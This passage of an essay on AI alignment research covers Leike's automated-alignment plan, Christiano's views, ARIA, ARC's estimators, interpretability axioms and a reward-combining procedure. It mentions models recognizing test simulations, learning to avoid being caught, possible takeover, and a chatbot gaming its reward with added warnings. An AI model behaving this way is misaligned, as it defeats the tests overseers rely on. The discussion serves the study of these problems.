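Leike responds to the objection about superhuman systems by arguing that people don't have to align them directly. People only need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to continue it. Human researchers could check its output because alignment is their own field.

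A reader of Leike's post replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model tend to make the same ones. This is a serious problem because agreement among the copies is then poor evidence that they are right.

The July 2026 incident, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and came six months after Leike's post, is also hard to reconcile with the most optimistic reading of the audits. Anthropic's later models did better in simulations, as one would hope if iteration works, but they also recognized the simulations more often.

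Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) explains why this pattern is worrying. If developers penalize the bad behaviour they can see, a model may learn either to behave well or to avoid being caught. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, where "break down" means that people can no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. Any extra time people then gain will probably be short and chaotic, so Christiano wants some of the thinking done in advance.

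Christiano answers the charge of drifting by saying that theory is only the first stage. Even in 2021, he expected applied work to end up far larger than theoretical work, and he wanted the two to proceed in parallel. He also saw a roughly even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming. By 2026 he thought that most alignment research should build scientific understanding, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods.

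The guaranteed-safe programme has had to adjust more. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a version of it, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected and that timely international agreement now looks less likely. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, which often involves verifying ordinary software. Verifying an AI model is much harder, and even ARC's theorists think proving tight bounds on interesting behaviour is out of reach for large networks.

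Almost everyone in this debate wants both theorems and tests, but they disagree about whether the failures researchers can study now resemble the ones that will matter later. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, agrees with Leike that researchers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If Christiano's estimate is about right, most effort should go into improving and testing existing methods, but putting none into alternatives would be reckless.

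### When axioms can help with untested theories

Economists have faced a similar choice. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) ask in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* why someone who only wants to predict behaviour should care about axioms. A formula and a list of axioms that have been proven equivalent fit the data equally well. If 78% of people choose as the formula predicts, 78% also satisfy the axioms, so the axioms add no evidence.

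Their answer is that axioms help economists judge a theory when data can't settle the matter. This happens in three situations:

- The theory is *undeveloped*. Around 1950, Leonard Savage used axioms to persuade leading economists to adopt expected utility as their standard model of risk, long before anyone could know how well it would predict.
- Every available theory has *failed* somewhere, and economists must still pick one.
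- The theory is *untestable* where it matters. For example, no ethical experiment can reproduce the stress of a trader with a fortune at stake.

Prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles, illustrates the roles of both tests and theorems. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's original version succeeded without a complete set of axioms because it predicted choices well in the simple gambles it covered. Economists then needed a version for gambles with many outcomes, where experiments become hard to interpret. An older formula by Ward Edwards looked like a natural extension. It replaces each probability p with a weight f(p), multiplies each weight by the value of its outcome, and adds the results.

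Suppose f(0.5) is 0.45, f(1) is 1, and each dollar is worth 1. A coin toss between $100 and $101 then has a value of 0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 101 = 90.45, so the formula ranks it below a certain $100, even though the coin toss can't pay less. This violates an axiom called *stochastic dominance*, which was enough to rule out the formula without an experiment. The replacement formula gives the better outcome a weight of 0.45 and the worse one the remaining 0.55, so the coin toss is worth 100.45.

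Gilboa and colleagues discuss descriptive economics, which tries to predict what people do. They treat normative uses separately and think axioms are obviously valuable there, because they can convince people that they want to follow a recommendation. They also set aside social choice and the Shapley value. Their three conditions therefore don't show when a company should use axioms to combine its users' preferences. These conditions apply more naturally to factual questions, such as how a system far more capable than today's will behave. Which of two answers an annotator will pick is also a factual question, but data can settle it, so axioms have little to add.

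Even where axioms help, the utility they define may not be what their users want to measure. Someone who consistently picks the better-paid job maximizes a "utility", but Gilboa and colleagues point out that this utility may have little to do with happiness.

### From a list of requirements to a standard

ARC changed the direction of its research because a list of requirements gave it no way to tell how well it was doing. It wanted a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. In an update on *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the 20 whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no other information, a sensible guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument shows that the first of these digits is 5, the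 guess should rise to 90.5.

The same kind of algorithm might estimate how often a neural network fails catastrophically, using arguments about its internal structure instead of waiting for a failure. To find out what a good estimator would look like, ARC proposed formal requirements:

- *Linearity*: the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y.
- *Iterated estimation*: the estimator's guess about what it will believe after seeing more arguments equals its current guess. After learning the first digit, it should expect its next estimate to be 90.5.
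- *Error orthogonality*: the estimator can't use its other estimates to predict its own errors.

An estimator that always returns 0 satisfies all three requirements, because it is linear, predicts that it will keep returning 0, and predicts no errors. ARC also wanted estimates to respect proofs, which excludes this estimator, but the example shows the weakness of using an estimator to evaluate itself. ARC saw drawbacks in this too, and tried replacing the estimator's own estimates of its errors with their true average over many problems. This *accuracy* requirement ran into obstacles on two test problems, even with small and simple sets of arguments. ARC rejected it and left open how to formalize the idea that errors should be unpredictable.

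ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a different goal, the *matching sampling principle*. ARC wants an algorithm that deduces a network's average output from the network's structure. Given the same computing time, the algorithm should be at least as accurate as averaging the network's outputs on, say, 10,000 random inputs. It may use an explanation of the network's structure. In the first version, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC now requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

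Knowing a problem's structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with a few million runs in total, and multiply the results.

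ARC says it previously had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether its methods were good enough, but now uses sampling as one. It can prove that an algorithm meets this standard, or run the algorithm and sampling and compare their errors. By late 2025, ARC had a method for estimating how likely a random point is to lie on the right side of many random planes. It also had a method for analyzing networks with random weights, and this method competed with sampling in experiments. ARC has since developed more general methods for a family of such problems.

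These are still far from the networks people use. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and put its chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. ARC uses "mechanistic" to mean deducing an answer from structure, but the term has no formal definition yet. The new standard does make failure easier to notice, and Christiano thinks that if the approach doesn't work, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

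### Axioms with a measured tolerance

An axiom can also include a tolerance, so that researchers measure how often it fails. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, do this for *mechanistic interpretations*, which describe the computation inside a neural network as a program that people can read. They divide the network and the program into the same number of steps and define translations between the network's internal numbers and the program's symbols. A valid interpretation must satisfy four axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε on random inputs:

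1. *Prefix equivalence*: if both run from the start to any given step, their internal states match.
2. *Component equivalence*: if a single step of the program starts from the network's actual state, its result matches the network's next state.
3. *Prefix replaceability*: if the program replaces all of the network's steps up to a given point, the final output stays the same.
4. *Component replaceability*: the same holds if the program replaces only one step.

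The first and third axioms are necessary because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong 5% of the time, the second axiom alone can't rule out a program that is always wrong by the end.

Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to solve a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of ten conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the network must determine whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies them all. It was right 99.76% of the time. According to their interpretation, the network first parses the conditions and then uses 34 internal units to test the 32 possible assignments, outputting "yes" if any unit activates.

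For the first stage, the program's state matched the network's on every test puzzle, giving an upper bound on ε of 0.004%. This comparison treats "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₁" as the same condition. If they are treated as different, the bound rises to 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because the order has little effect on the rest of the network, but the axiom doesn't determine what should count as equal.

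For the 34 units, they compared a simple description, in which each unit responds to any assignment on a list, with a more complicated one based on decision trees:

| What goes wrong | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The program's internal state differs from the network's | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The answer changes when the program replaces the network up to this point | 0.29% | 1.28% |

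The decision trees describe the units better, but the simple description preserves more of the answers, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict them. Palumbo and colleagues set no maximum for ε in advance, so readers have to decide whether 18% is good enough.

They also tested a well-known interpretation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The match was perfect when they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the numbers in the second step to one decimal place, the bound on ε was 100%. They warn that a generous definition of equality weakens the first two axioms as checks on what happens inside the network.

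The advantage of this method is that it turns a disagreement about whether an interpretation is valid into one about a number, the inputs, or a stated definition. Its main drawback is that the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the test. Both networks are also tiny, and Palumbo and colleagues say that their axioms may not always be sufficient.

### Choosing what to prove

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. ARIA's programme is building tools meant to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and designs with proofs of correctness. In one approach that Ammann describes, AI does the difficult search for evidence that a system meets its specification, and a small, trusted program checks that evidence. Lean is a widely used checker for mathematical proofs.

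Easy proof checking should prevent some of the mistakes in the history of alignment axioms. Lean would have rejected the flawed uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients. But Kleinberg's clustering theorem is correct, so Lean would have accepted it, along with its consistency axiom. That axiom can require two tight pairs of points to stay in one cluster, which people don't want, and no proof checker can detect this problem.

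If proofs keep getting easier to produce but axioms don't get easier to judge, skill at choosing what to prove is likely to become scarcer than skill at proving it. Ammann makes a related point about ARIA's programme, that as verification scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, which people then have to audit carefully.

Uniqueness theorems may also become less impressive as proofs get easier to produce. A developer who already prefers some method can ask an AI system for a list of plausible axioms that only this method satisfies. The Borda count and Split Cycle each have a uniqueness theorem, and soon most methods could have one. Readers will then learn little from the fact that a method has such a theorem, and will have to compare its axioms with those of rival methods.

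AI systems can also help by looking for cases where an axiom gives a strange result. ARIA is funding tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Such tools make objections easier to find, but someone still has to decide which ones matter, and people affected by the decision may reasonably want a say.

### A procedure for combining written principles

Suppose a company has three written principles for its chatbot: be helpful, be honest and avoid harm. A separate model scores each response from 0 to 10 on each principle, and the company needs to combine the scores into one reward. Response A scores 9, 9 and 3, and response B scores 6 on all three. A simple average prefers A, by 7 to 6. The company could proceed in this order:

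1. *Settle the value judgements by argument.* The company has to decide whether more help can make up for more harm. Suppose it decides that any response scoring below 5 on harmlessness should rank below every response that scores 5 or more. It also requires Pareto optimality, so a response that is better on all three principles must get a higher reward. It should put both axioms through the checks used on Kleinberg's and the others, and set the error rate it will tolerate before it sees any results.

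2. *Prove what follows for the formula.* One candidate gives −1 to every response below the limit and the average score to the rest. This violates Pareto optimality, because responses with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 8, 8, 4 both get −1. Subtracting 10 from the average of every response below the limit fixes this. If one response is better than another on all three principles, its average is higher, and it can't be below the limit unless the other is too. The proof covers the ranking of single responses. A policy with a 1% chance of giving a response below the limit loses only about 0.1 in average reward to the subtraction, so the company must also decide how large that chance may be.

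3. *Measure the reward on unseen cases.* The proof takes the three scores as given, so the company should compare them with the judgements of people who know the subject, on responses that nobody used to build the scoring model. If it trains a single, faster reward model to imitate the formula, the proof no longer applies, since training can override even unanimous preferences. It can instead count how often the new model reverses pairs in which one response is better on all three principles. With no reversals in 300 independent pairs, the upper bound is 1%. Some pairs should include the highest-scoring responses that a search can find, because training will push the chatbot towards those.

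4. *Measure the trained policy.* The company should do a short training run with the actual chatbot, then have people rate its new responses on each principle without seeing the reward. It should also count responses below the harmlessness limit, in situations that the chatbot is unlikely to recognize as tests.

If these results conflict, what to do depends on what each result covers. Suppose the reward rises during training, but people find the responses no less harmful. The chatbot may have learned to add warnings that the scoring model rates highly. The proof is still correct, because it covers only how to combine the scores, but it is no reason to release the chatbot. The company should correct the scoring model using the new responses and then test it on fresh ones.

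If the formula itself reverses a pair despite a proof that it can't, one of the proof's conditions must be false in practice. For example, the software might round rewards to whole numbers, which creates ties. The company should trust the measurement about what the software does and look for the condition that failed.

A conflict between the axioms and people's judgements is harder to resolve. Suppose a nurse asks which dose of a drug is dangerous, and an accurate answer scores 4 on harmlessness. Everyone who sees the case wants the chatbot to answer, but the company's rule ranks that answer below a useless one. If the score is wrong, the company should correct the scoring model. If people think 4 is the right score and still want the answer after hearing the reasons for the limit, the limit is wrong. The company should then return to the first step and repeat the later ones with new test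 cases, because it has already used the old ones to revise the rule.

The trained chatbot may also do well even if the reward model exceeds the tolerated number of reversals. If the reversals turn out to be harmless for this chatbot, the company could reasonably release it. But another team that used the same reward model to train a different chatbot, or to train one for much longer, would have to repeat the last two steps.
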